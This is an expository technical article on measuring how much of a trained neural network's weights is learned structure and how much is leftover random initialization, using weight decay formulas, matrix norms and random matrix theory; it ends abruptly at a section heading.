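# Separating learned structure from initialization noise in trained neural network weights

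## Weights, random initialization and the claim to be tested

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, a program sets the weights to random values. Both this step and the values it produces are called initialization. Training then gradually adjusts the weights until the function does something useful, such as labeling photographs or continuing a sentence. Some of what the trained weights contain comes from training, and some may be left over from initialization. Researchers who want to explain how a network works would like to know how much comes from each, because random values that don't affect what the network does need no explanation.

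### Why the weights start out random

A network sends its input through a series of layers. Each layer has a weight matrix, a grid of weights with a row for every output and a column for every input. For example, if the matrix has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), the input (1, 2) gives a first output of 3×1 + 0×2 = 3 and a second of 0×1 + 4×2 = 8. The network applies a simple nonlinear step between layers. In rectified linear unit (ReLU) networks, this step changes negative outputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Real layers are larger. One with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, and Llama 3 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has about 405 billion in total.

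A network's starting weights are drawn at random to make the units of a layer differ (a unit computes one output), and they carry no information about the task. If every weight started at the same value, all the units in a layer would compute the same output and receive the same correction, so they would stay identical, and a layer of 256 units could compute no more than a layer of one. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example with a 16-unit layer. The corrections differ between units by 0.00 when the starting weights are constant, and by up to 0.16 when they are random.

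The variance of the initial weights affects whether the signal grows or shrinks from layer to layer. Each output, before the ReLU, is a sum of n products, where n is the width of the previous layer. If the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance v, the sum has variance n × v × the average squared input. ReLU sets the negative half of the previous layer's outputs to zero, which halves that average. Each layer therefore multiplies the signal's variance by nv/2, so the variance stays constant only if v = 2/n. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived this rule in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* and used it to train a 30-layer network that stalled completely under the older rule, v = 1/n. Both rules worked for a 22-layer network.

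At width 256, the 2/n rule gives a standard deviation of about 0.09. Dive into Deep Learning calculates the effect of other choices. With a standard deviation of 0.01, each layer multiplies the training signal by 0.0128, so nine layers weaken it by a factor of roughly 10^17. With a standard deviation of 1, the multiplier is 128, and nine layers amplify the signal by about 10^19. After ten passes through the data, a network with ten hidden layers that starts at 0.01 still classifies ten kinds of clothing no better than chance, while the same network under the 2/n rule gets about 86 percent right. Software libraries often default to other scales, but these are also known distributions, so an analyst who has lost the starting values can usually still find out which distribution they came from.

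### Gradient descent and weight decay

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, outputs a + b and has a target of 3, so the loss is (a + b − 3)². If training starts at a = 1 and b = 0, the gradient is −4 for both weights, and the first step at a learning rate of 0.1 raises them by 0.4, to 1.4 and 0.4. The steps shrink as the sum approaches 3, and training ends at a = 2 and b = 1. The difference a − b stays at 1 throughout because the loss does not depend on it. Training from (5, −4) ends at (6, −3), which fits the target equally well. The displacement, meaning the final weights minus the starting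 weights, is (1, 1) in both cases. The difference between a and b is leftover initialization, meaning the part of the final weights that still comes from their random starting values.

Real networks also have directions in weight space that training leaves unchanged. Singh, in *what do neural network weights reliably learn?*, writes the final weights as the starting weights plus a part that lies in the span of the inputs, because each correction is an error signal multiplied by an input. If a corner pixel is black (zero) in every training image, every correction to its weights is zero, so under plain gradient descent those weights keep their initial values.

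Most modern training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step by a small fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay setting. With both at 0.1, each step of the two-weight example multiplies the weights by 0.99 before applying the gradient. The gradient doesn't restore the difference between a and b, so the difference falls from 1 to 0.37 after 100 steps and to 0.00004 after 1,000. The gradient does keep pushing the sum back up, so it stays close to 3 and both weights end near 1.5.

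Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, wrote out the general formula for AdamW, a widely used variant of gradient descent that adapts the step for each weight and applies decay separately:

final weights = s × starting weights + the sum of all updates, each shrunk by the decay that came after it

Here s is the product of (1 − learning rate × decay setting) over every training step. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), language model developers typically set the decay to 0.1, and the averaging spans roughly 1/(learning rate × decay) steps. At a constant learning rate of 0.0005, this is 20,000 steps. Training for many times that long leaves almost nothing of the initial weights.

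### Two measures of a matrix's size

The earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) maps the inputs of length one to an ellipse whose half-axes have lengths 4 and 3. These lengths are the matrix's singular values. The largest, 4, is the spectral norm, the most the matrix can stretch any input of length one. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(9 + 16) = 5. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

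The two measures differ greatly on a random matrix. A 256-by-256 matrix with entries of variance 2/n has a Frobenius norm of about 22.6, since its squared entries add up to about 512. Its spectral norm is only about 2.8, because the contributions of random entries to any one output mostly cancel. Suppose training adds a single pattern with a singular value of 6, which reads one input direction and writes to one output direction. The pattern accounts for 36 of the new total of about 548, or less than 7 percent of the squared entries. Yet it stretches its input direction more than twice as much as the random part stretches any direction. It also takes only 512 numbers to describe, 256 for each direction, instead of 65,536. The learned pattern therefore dominates the spectral norm, even though about 93 percent of the squared Frobenius norm is left over from initialization.

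### The claim and its three questions

The claim is that much of a trained network's weight content is left over from initialization, so a description of what the network learned could be far shorter than the weights. The made-up matrix illustrates this claim, but real training is much messier. *Random matrix theory analysis of neural network weight matrices* gives one reason to take the claim seriously. In image-recognition networks, most singular values still follow the predictions for random matrices after training, which suggests that "major parts of weights remain random". The clear deviations are at the largest singular values. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue that many parameters take no part in the computation, and they propose treating a trained network as a core algorithm plus some noise.

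The "therefore" in the claim covers a lot of ground. It runs together three questions:

1. How much of the starting values remains in the final weights?
2. Does the remainder affect what the network does?
3. Does the remainder make an explanation of the network longer?

How much of the initialization remains after training depends heavily on the training recipe. In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights* (2020), Jesus, Antunes and colleagues wrote the letter "a" into the starting weights of a small network by setting the entries around it to zero. After 1,000 passes of gradient descent over a collection of handwritten symbols, the letter was still easy to read, and most weights had barely moved. Weight decay can erase the starting values, but Bordt and colleagues used the formula above to calculate that a 124-million-parameter language model still held some of them at the end of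 training. In OLMo-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, even the updates from the first 40 percent of training had decayed to nothing, so the starting values, which are older, had too.

The effect of the remainder on behavior is hard to establish, because the starting weights can influence a trained network's behavior even if what is left of them in the final weights does not. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained the same image classifier from starting weights of 25 different scales. Under gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0 percent for the smallest scale to 58.6 percent for the largest, although every version fit its training data almost perfectly. With Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, the spread was 4.3 points. A well-tuned recipe with a higher learning rate and weight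 decay removed the spread. These experiments track the overall scale of the starting weights, so they do not show whether any particular starting value survived.

Subtler effects of initialization can persist through long training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, compared partly trained language models with their untrained versions on random input. The correlation was weak, but consistently higher than for models from a different random initialization. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models on the same data in the same order, changing only the initialization. A classifier could identify which model wrote a text 39.9 percent of the time, against 33.3 percent for guessing. Both effects are real but small. Either could arise because the initialization steered training toward one solution and then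 disappeared from the weights.

Interventions on the weights provide more direct evidence, but it is mixed. In *Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks* (2018), networks lost surprisingly little performance when most of their weights stayed frozen at random values. Such a network is mostly leftover initialization by construction, but its trained weights have adapted to those particular random values and would no longer fit different ones. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) found that after only a few hundred training steps, networks did not perform well when their weights were replaced with fresh random ones, even if the original signs were kept. In contrast, Bushnaq and colleagues point to a small network for modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) whose loss improves when certain parts are removed.

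Whether leftover initialization noise lengthens an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, studies how to predict a network's behavior from its weights. It notes that a random string has no description much shorter than itself, yet one can convey everything important about it by saying that it is random. ARC treats a freshly initialized network as the easy case. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for estimating the average output of such networks without running them. Leftover initialization might therefore add almost no length to an account of typical behavior. But a proof about one exact set of weights has to bound every term, including those that nobody can explain.

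ARC's position on this has shifted. In the essay *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher doubts that any method could identify which facts about a network need explaining. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the explanation need only include the learned structure, and that the endless unimportant details can be handled with extra computing time. ARC has yet to carry out this plan on a trained network of any size.

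### Other things that go by the name of noise

Initialization is only one source of apparent randomness in weights. Each training step normally uses a small random batch of examples, so each update depends partly on which examples were drawn. Wang and Aitchison (2024) show in *How to set AdamW's weight decay* that the weights under AdamW amount to an exponential moving average of these noisy updates. This batch noise enters during training, so it remains in the displacement when we subtract the starting weights. It may also have more influence than initialization, since Suzuki and colleagues found that the order of the training data had a clearer effect on a model's word frequencies than the initialization did.

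Memorized detail can look as patternless as initialization noise. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack", and *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* treats this as a brute fact about the training data, with no deeper reason inside the network. A long table of such facts may have no description much shorter than itself. But the network learned the table and uses it, so an analyst who removed it as noise would damage the model.

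"Noise" can also mean whatever the analyst has not yet understood. In this sense it describes the analyst's knowledge, and the label can be entirely wrong about the weights. ARC gives the extreme case. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from the code beyond what the program does. A network with its weights scrambled in that way would be full of structure, but no practical search would find a pattern. Failing to find a pattern is therefore weak evidence that a weight came from initialization, and a saved copy of the starting weights is much better evidence.

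## Measuring how far the weights moved when the starting weights are known

An analyst who has a copy of the starting weights can compute the displacement of each matrix by subtracting them from the trained weights, even for a large model. The result is harder to interpret, because the same displacement can amount to 3 percent of a layer by one measure and 100 percent by another, and because weight decay adds a negative multiple of the starting weights to it.

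### Finding the start and subtracting it

Some developers publish the starting weights, as the research group EleutherAI did for its Pythia family of language models. According to *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), the 1.4-billion-parameter version has 154 public checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from one training run. They cover steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) also uses a step-0 checkpoint of OLMo 3, but the earliest checkpoint it uses of the older OLMo 2 is from step 1,000. Subtracting a step-1,000 checkpoint from the trained weights would treat everything the model learned in its first thousand steps as part of the starting weights.

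Without a saved copy, the analyst can rerun the initialization code with the original random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws. The same seed gives the same weights only if the software also makes its draws in the same order, so the regenerated weights need checking. A wrong start is easy to recognize because two independent random matrices of equal size are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the distance between them is about √2 times the size of either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports this distance between the starting weights of Pythia-160M and those of variants with other seeds. In another of its checks, an early update that should have nearly matched the original model's had a cosine of only 0.67 with it, so published seeds and checkpoints, though good evidence, should be tested before use.

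Four measurements per weight matrix cover most of what an analyst needs:

- the Frobenius norm of the displacement, divided by the Frobenius norm of the start
- the same ratio for the spectral norm
- the cosine between the starting and final weights, with each matrix written out as one long list of numbers (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated)
- the singular values of the displacement, which show how many directions the change uses

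A single total of weight movement for the whole network can mislead, because a few matrices may dominate it. Language models have an input table with one row of weights, called an embedding, for each token (a word or piece of a word). They also have an output table that turns the last layer's result into a score for each token. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, calculate that these two tables hold 73 percent of the weights in the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, but 9 percent in the model with 2.8 billion. A total for the smaller model would mostly measure how far its tables moved.

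### Why the norm decides the answer

A 4096-by-4096 matrix whose starting entries have variance 1/4096 has a Frobenius norm of about 64, because its squared entries add up to about 4096² × 1/4096 = 4096. Its spectral norm is about 2, because the largest singular value of a random n-by-n matrix with entries of standard deviation σ is about 2σ√n. If training adds a rank-one update with a singular value of 2, both norms of the update are 2. Relative to the starting matrix, the weights have then moved by about 3 percent in the Frobenius norm (2/64) and about 100 percent in the spectral norm (2/2).

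Both figures are correct, but they describe different inputs. The starting matrix turns a random input of length 1 into an output of length about 1. Such an input has a component of only about 1/64 along the direction the update responds to, so the update adds an output of length about 2/64, which is the Frobenius figure. For an input of length 1 that lies exactly along that direction, the update adds an output of length 2, twice what the starting matrix would typically produce. Which figure is more relevant depends on the inputs the layer receives in practice.

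Gradient descent aligns each update with the input that caused it, because the update is an error signal multiplied by that input. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, show that the alignment is perfect for a single training example. They also measured it for batches of images in networks with 300 units per hidden layer, along with the stable rank of the updates. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, and it is a rough count of the directions that matter. Even for large batches, it stayed below 10 out of a possible 300, and the alignment hardly fell. In the 4096 example, the starting weights have a stable rank of about 1,024 and the update has a stable rank of 1. The spectral norm is therefore the better guide to how much a layer's behavior changed on the inputs that the network trains on.

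The Frobenius norm is still useful, because comparing the two ratios helps to identify the kind of change. Here are three changes to the same 4096-by-4096 matrix:

| Change | Frobenius displacement | Spectral displacement | Cosine with start | Singular values of the displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One added pattern of size 2 | 3% | 100% | 0.9995 | a single value of 2 |
| All weights shrunk by 26% | 26% | 26% | 1 | spread from 0 to 0.52 |
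| New random noise, 26% as large as the start | 26% | 26% | 0.97 | spread from 0 to 0.52 |

An analyst who looked only at the cosine would conclude that the added pattern changed almost nothing, and it would rank far below a uniform shrinking, which leaves every weight in proportion, by the Frobenius norm alone. Real displacements mix all three kinds of change, and the singular values help separate a few strong patterns from a diffuse remainder.

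Subtraction also makes small patterns easier to see. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard inequality that no singular value of a matrix can move by more than the spectral norm of the change. If the displacement is small, the singular values of the final matrix mostly reflect the initialization, and what training added may show up only as an outlier or two. Subtracting one checkpoint from another removes that background.

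### Lazy training and feature learning

A network's output can change a lot while its weights barely move in either norm. Suppose the last layer adds up n hidden values of size about 1, each multiplied by a random weight of size about 1/√n. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the output is also of size about 1. Training then shifts every weight by 1/n in whichever direction raises the output. The effects of these shifts add up instead of canceling, so the output rises by about 1. At n = 4096, the output has changed by about its original size, while each weight has changed by only about 1/64 of its own.

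In lazy training, the features, meaning the values that the hidden layers compute, stay close to what the random starting weights produced, and training mainly learns how to combine them. In feature learning, the features change substantially. The distinction matters when trying to discard the leftover initialization, because the final layer of a lazily trained network depends on features that the random weights compute.

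Yang and colleagues turn feature learning into a condition on weight matrices. They ask that a typical hidden value be of size about 1 at any width, and that an update change it by an amount that does not shrink as the network gets wider. A vector of n values of size 1 has length √n. To turn one such vector into another, a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs must stretch its input by √(n_out/n_in). The spectral condition follows:

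spectral norm of the weights ∝ √(n_out/n_in), and spectral norm of each update ∝ √(n_out/n_in)

The constants of proportionality must not depend on the width. Larger updates make training diverge as networks get wider. If the spectral norm of the updates falls below this scale in every layer, the features of a very wide network barely change. The update in the 4096 example satisfies the condition because the layer is square and both spectral norms are about 2.

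The condition explains why wide networks can seem to keep their starting weights. If the spectral norms of the starting weights and the rank-one update both stay at 2 as the width n grows, the spectral displacement is 100 percent at every width. The Frobenius displacement is 2/√n, which is 12.5 percent at width 256, 3.1 percent at 4,096 and 1.6 percent at 16,384. Each weight therefore moves less relative to its size as the width grows, although the layer learns just as much.

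To check this, Yang and colleagues trained small networks to tell airplanes from automobiles in 200 images, with hidden widths n from 16 to 4,096. They compared two rules for setting the starting scale and the learning rate. Under the maximal update parametrization, which satisfies the spectral condition, the relative change in the features stayed roughly constant as width grew, as did the spectral displacement of the middle matrix. Under the older neural tangent parametrization, both fell in proportion to 1/√n, a sixteenfold drop over this range. The Frobenius displacement shrank as width grew, even where the spectral displacement held steady. The task is tiny, but the experiment is enough to show that a network whose weights hardly moved did not necessarily learn few features. The regime is also partly the developer's choice, because rescaling the network's output and lowering the learning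 rate to match turns the neural tangent parametrization into the maximal update parametrization.

In a 2020 experiment by Jesus and colleagues, a letter stamped into a network's starting weights stayed readable after training. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 10 to 1,000 units each on three sets of small images, using plain gradient descent on small batches at a learning rate of 0.1. Their description of the training doesn't mention weight decay. On the hardest set, with 369 kinds of handwritten symbols, networks with more than about 300 units per hidden layer reached a low loss and stayed near their starting weights. Somewhat narrower networks learned for a while and then diverged, and the letter in a 256-unit network disappeared. The narrowest networks drifted far from their starting weights and never learned well.

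Jesus and colleagues suggest that gradient descent can find good solutions only near the random starting point, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They measured the root-mean-square change per weight, which behaves like the Frobenius norm and should fall with width even in networks that learn features. Failure could also cause the large distances rather than result from them, because a diverging network produces huge gradients that move its weights far from the start. They also trained without weight decay, so nothing in the training recipe pulled the starting values toward zero. Language models trained with decay can lose their starting values completely and still learn very well, as the next calculation shows.

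### How weight decay erases the start

AdamW's rule for a single weight is:

new weight = (1 − learning rate × decay) × old weight − learning rate × step

The step depends on recent gradients. Each update multiplies what is left of the starting value by the factor in parentheses, which is why the coefficient s in the earlier formula is the product of these factors over all updates. Because each factor is just below 1, the product is very close to

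s = e^(−decay × sum of all learning rates)

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each update removes 0.003 percent of what remains of the starting weights. About 74 percent remains after 10,000 updates and 5 percent after 100,000, a half-life of about 23,000 updates. A warm-up or slow decline in the learning rate changes the fraction remaining only by changing the sum of the learning rates over all updates.

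Whether a real run erases its starting weights therefore depends on how many averaging timescales it lasts, where one timescale is 1/(learning rate × decay) updates. In *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, Wang and Aitchison found that the best timescale, measured in passes through the training data, stays roughly the same as the dataset grows. They tested this on two kinds of image classifier and a 124-million-parameter language model. So a developer who tunes the decay this way and keeps the number of passes fixed will leave about the same fraction of the starting weights on a large dataset as on a small one.

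Changing a model's width can unintentionally change the fraction of its starting values that remains after training. A common rule makes the learning rate inversely proportional to width, and many developers apply it without changing the weight decay setting. A model four times as wide then has a timescale four times as long. If the narrow model kept 5 percent of its starting values, the wide one keeps 47 percent after the same number of updates. Wang and Aitchison recommend raising the decay in proportion to width, which returns the fraction to 5 percent. Their aim is to improve training rather than to remove the starting values, and they cite follow-up work on large language models that found the same benefit.

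Weight decay also complicates the subtraction. The displacement equals the accumulated updates plus (s − 1) times the starting matrix. At s = 0.74, that second term is the starting matrix with its signs reversed, at 26 percent of its original size. In the 4096 example, it produces random-looking singular values up to 0.52, which an analyst could mistake for batch noise or many weak learned patterns. Subtracting s times the starting matrix, instead of the whole matrix, removes this term.

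The coefficient s is also limited because it tracks only the original values. Gradients can restore part of the starting pattern that decay removes, or amplify it. In the networks Jesus and colleagues studied, weights that started out large tended to grow further in the same direction. An analyst can check for this by finding the multiple of the starting weights that best fits the final weights and comparing it with s. If the fitted multiple is clearly larger, training has reinforced some of the starting pattern, so that part is not merely left over from initialization.

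### What replaces the start

A low s shows that the starting values are gone, but the values that replaced them may also be largely random. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) studies this in OLMo 2, whose training recipe applies weight decay to the hidden matrices but not to the input table. The one-billion-parameter version uses a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and a weight decay of 0.1. With these settings and the published schedule, the formula gives an s for the hidden matrices of 22 percent after 40,000 updates and 2 percent after 100,000. By the end of the main training stage, at 1.9 million updates, s is about 10^−22, which is negligible.

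The size of the matrices at that point depends mostly on the optimizer's settings and little on the starting weights or the data. In a model that Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi proposed in 2024, noisy updates push each weight around at random while decay pulls it toward zero. The two effects balance at a typical size of √(learning rate / (2 × decay)), which is about 0.045 here. Nakatsuka and Kubo found that the hidden matrices were 80 to 98 percent of the predicted size between 70,000 and 300,000 updates.

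The exempt input table has no such balance, and its typical entry grew from 0.020 at the start to 0.068 after 40,000 updates and 0.153 after 300,000. The measured drift was 70 to 85 percent of what a pure random walk with the same learning rates would produce. Here s is exactly 1, so the starting values are still fully present, but the later changes are much larger. If those changes are unrelated to the starting values, the starting values account for less than 2 percent of the table's squared size after 300,000 updates, and the cosine between the table and its starting values is about 0.13.

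These figures show that much of a displacement can be batch noise, so its size is poor evidence of how much a network learned. They don't mean that the model learned little.

### Measurements on public language models

Lopardo and colleagues compared the input and output tables of three language models with their own step-0 weights. They calculated the cosine for each token and averaged over tokens:

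| Model | Updates | Input table | Output table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B (July 2024) | 20,000 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-1B | 143,000 (end of training) | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The squared cosine is the share of a row's squared length that still lies along its starting direction. For a Pythia-1B row with the average cosine, this share is 10 percent in the input table and 4 percent in the output table. Both cosines are well above chance, since unrelated rows of 2,048 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. The OLMo values come from early in training and would presumably fall further with more training.

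The output table changes faster than the input table in all three models, partly because its rows receive corrections more often. At every position in the text, the model assigns some probability to every token, so every output row receives a correction, however small. An input row receives one only when its token appears.

This makes the averages hard to interpret. An average cosine of 0.32 could mean that every row still slightly resembles its starting values, or that the rows for common tokens no longer resemble theirs at all while the rows for rare tokens have barely changed. A token has to be extremely rare for its row to move much less than others, because Adam divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, which gives rare tokens larger steps when they appear. In a simulation by Nakatsuka and Kubo, a weight whose token appeared in 1 percent of batches drifted half as far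 as one whose token appeared in every batch.

The embedding rows of tokens that never appear in training are the clearest case of leftover initialization in a language model. Developers often round the size of the embedding table up to a convenient number, which adds padding rows that belong to no token. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* compared these rows at step 1 and at the end of training in three Pythia-160M variants, and found a cosine similarity above 0.999999997 for every row. The rows had become shorter, as expected from weight decay, but had otherwise not changed.

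Dividing a padding row's final length by its starting length also measures s directly, without requiring the learning-rate schedule. The result applies to every other matrix that had the same learning rates and decay. The method fails for a model like OLMo 2, which exempts the input table from decay, because an unused input row should keep its starting values exactly even as those of the hidden matrices decay.

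Weight decay on unused rows can be a practical problem. In training a language model for Indian languages, developers set the gradients of the old token embeddings to zero to keep them fixed while new ones were trained. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that weight decay still moved the old rows by about 4 percent over 8,000 updates. That run scored 34 percent on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, against 79 percent for the original model. The report attributes the drop to the drift, but this was probably not the only cause, since accuracy returned to 79 percent only after the developers also added some of the original languages to the training data.

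Output-table rows for tokens that never occur in the data are a worse sample of the initialization, because training still moves them. The model learns to give these tokens a low probability, and each correction pushes their rows away from the current output of the last hidden layer. These pushes add up along one shared direction. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) measured the output tables of already trained models before and after retraining on new text, and found that most of the displacement lay in a single direction. The predicted direction is the opposite of the average last-layer output, which can be computed before retraining with a single pass over the new text.

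Researchers have studied the hidden layers less, although these hold most of the weights in a large model. Lopardo and colleagues measured only the two tables, so the claim that OLMo 2's hidden matrices lost their starting values is based on the decay formula, not on subtracting the starting weights from the trained ones. *Sign Lock-In* (2026) reports that the random signs of starting weights tend to persist through training. This is compatible with the decay result, because once decay has reduced the starting values to a negligible fraction, a weight keeps its original sign only if the updates kept it on that side of zero, and its present value came from training.

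## Separating signal from noise in the final weights alone

Many networks circulate without their starting weights, and an analyst can't subtract a start that nobody kept. The final weights still contain some evidence of what training added, because the singular values of a large random matrix are almost completely predictable. A singular value that doesn't fit the prediction needs another explanation. Physicists have long studied atomic nuclei this way, and financial analysts have used the same idea on stock prices. For a weight matrix, the procedure has four steps:

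1. Compute the singular values. In a convolutional layer the weights form a four-dimensional array, so rearrange them into a matrix first.
2. Fit the Marchenko-Pastur law, which gives the singular values of a purely random matrix, to the bulk, the crowded range where most of the values lie.
3. Mark the outliers, meaning the singular values beyond the edges of the fitted law.
4. Test whether the singular vectors, the input and output directions that belong to each singular value, also look random.

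The procedure assumes that a trained matrix is the sum of a random matrix with independent entries and a few learned patterns. It can't identify the source of the random part, because leftover initialization and batch noise can produce exactly the same bulk.

### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Take a matrix with n rows and m columns, where n is at least m, and fill it with independent random entries of mean zero and standard deviation σ. Write τ for σ√n. If the matrix is large, its singular values fill a range with two sharp edges:

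lower edge = τ(1 − √(m/n)), upper edge = τ(1 + √(m/n))

Between the edges, the density of singular values at ν is

(n/m) × √((upper² − ν²)(ν² − lower²)) / (πτ²ν)

The 4096-by-4096 example from the previous section has entries of variance 1/4096, so τ is 1 and the edges are 0 and 2. The density simplifies to √(4 − ν²)/π, a quarter circle, and half the singular values lie below 0.81. A 4096-by-1024 matrix with the same entry variance has edges at 0.5 and 1.5. The exact distribution of the entries makes little difference. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, note that uniform and Gaussian starting weights produce the same distribution of singular values.

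The gaps between neighboring singular values of a random matrix also follow a characteristic distribution. When the gaps are rescaled so that their average is 1, the density of a gap of size g is (πg/2) × e^(−πg²/4). Fewer than 1 percent of the gaps are below a tenth of the average, compared with almost 10 percent for points scattered independently. This distribution holds for a much wider class of random matrices than the Marchenko-Pastur law does, so matching it is weaker evidence that the entries are independent noise.

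### How strong a learned pattern must be to show up

Suppose training adds a single rank-one pattern of size θ to the 4096-by-4096 matrix. An outlier appears only if θ is greater than 1. This threshold is called the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché (BBP) transition, after the three mathematicians who described it in 2005. Above the threshold, the outlier is at θ + 1/θ for this matrix, according to the general formula in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (Forner, Maloney and Rosenow, 2025). The squared cosine between the outlier's singular vector and the pattern's true direction, called the squared overlap, is 1 − 1/θ².

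| Size of the learned pattern | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 (no outlier) | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.94 |

A pattern of size 2 appears at 2.5 because the random part adds to its output. As in the previous section, an input of length 1 along the pattern's direction gets an output of length 2 from the pattern and about 1 from the random part. The two outputs point in unrelated directions, so the total has length √(4 + 1), or about 2.24. Tilting the input slightly toward directions where the random part lengthens the total output raises this to 2.5. For a pattern of size 0.9, the same calculation gives only 1.35, and tilting the input can't raise this above the 2 that the random part alone produces in some other direction.

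An undetectable pattern can still matter, because a pattern of size 0.9 adds almost as much output as the whole random part when the input lies along the pattern's direction.

The outlier also overstates the pattern's size and only partly matches its direction. Solving ν = θ + 1/θ for θ recovers the true size, so an observed 2.5 gives a true size of 2. No formula recovers the exact direction. In this example, a quarter of the squared length of each singular vector points in random directions. Even with the best possible rescaling, the outlier misses 44 percent of the pattern's squared Frobenius norm (1 − 0.75²).

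For other matrices the threshold is τ × (m/n)^(1/4), so it falls in proportion to the noise. If weight decay halves the random part and the pattern survives, patterns half as large become detectable.

### Estimating the edge

The analyst has to estimate τ from a spectrum (the full set of singular values) that includes the outliers. Computing τ from all the weights would count the learned part as noise and set the edge too high. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) instead uses the median squared singular value, which a few outliers hardly affect. Thamm and colleagues set the lower edge at the smallest observed singular value and fit the upper edge and τ separately. The extra freedom makes a good fit easier to achieve, so a good fit is weaker evidence.

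*Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) compared two common estimators on image classifiers. Bulk eigenvalue matching takes the middle 60 percent of the singular values and finds the τ at which they best match the values expected at those ranks. Gaussian broadening replaces each singular value with a small bell curve, adds the curves and fits the law to the total.

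In the first layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, matching found 226 outliers among 1,024 singular values and broadening found 260. On handwritten digits, an easier task, they found 51 and 47. The disagreement makes little practical difference because the disputed values lie close to the edge, where an outlier has almost no overlap with a true pattern. For the CIFAR-10 layer, Nishikawa and colleagues calculated a weighted average of the expected squared overlaps, which was 0.969 for one method and 0.971 for the other.

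They also account for how the largest singular value of a finite random matrix fluctuates around the edge, which the Tracy-Widom distribution describes. This correction is tiny for large matrices. At a 10 percent false-alarm rate, it moves the cutoff in the 4096-by-4096 example from 2 to about 2.001. The larger risk is that the model of independent noise plus a few patterns is wrong. Both estimators assume this model, so their agreement isn't evidence for it.

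The number of outliers is also a poor measure of how much a layer learned. In the same study, a digit classifier trained on batches of 64 images had more and much larger outliers in its first layer than one trained on batches of 256, but their test accuracies were similar, at 98.43 and 98.24 percent.

### Shuffling the entries as a baseline

An analyst can avoid some of these assumptions by randomly shuffling a matrix's entries and recomputing the singular values. Shuffling keeps the weights' values but randomizes their positions, so an outlying singular value that disappears must have depended on how the weights were arranged.

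Shuffling also preserves the learned part's contribution to the matrix's total size, which raises the edge. If learned patterns make up half of the squared Frobenius norm, the shuffled edge is about 41 percent above the edge of the noise alone. The shuffled baseline then misses patterns that a good fit to the bulk would detect.

Some outliers remain after shuffling. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) calls them correlation traps and attributes them to a few extremely large entries or to a nonzero average weight. Even a small average is enough to produce one. In the 4096-by-4096 example, shifting every weight by 3 percent of a standard deviation adds a rank-one pattern of size 2, which produces an outlier at 2.5 both before and after shuffling.

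Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, trained a small network on 1,000 digit images for up to ten million steps. Its test accuracy rose and much later collapsed, although it still classified the training images almost perfectly. At the checkpoints they examined in detail, the shuffled first layer had no outliers before the rise or at peak accuracy, but had nine after the collapse. Some outliers in their experiments had no effect on the network's behavior, and others supported useful predictions. An outlier therefore shows that a matrix departs from the random model, but not that it contains a useful pattern.

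Prakash and Martin also warn about the p-values often reported with such fits. A p-value is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the data were random. The standard formula assumes independent data points and a law fixed in advance, but singular values repel each other and the analyst has fitted τ to the same data. Before the collapse, the formula gave p-values of almost exactly 1, a sign that it was unsuitable for these data. A better way to calibrate the p-value is to generate many complete random matrices, fit each one in the same way and compare their mismatches with the observed one.

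### Testing the singular vectors

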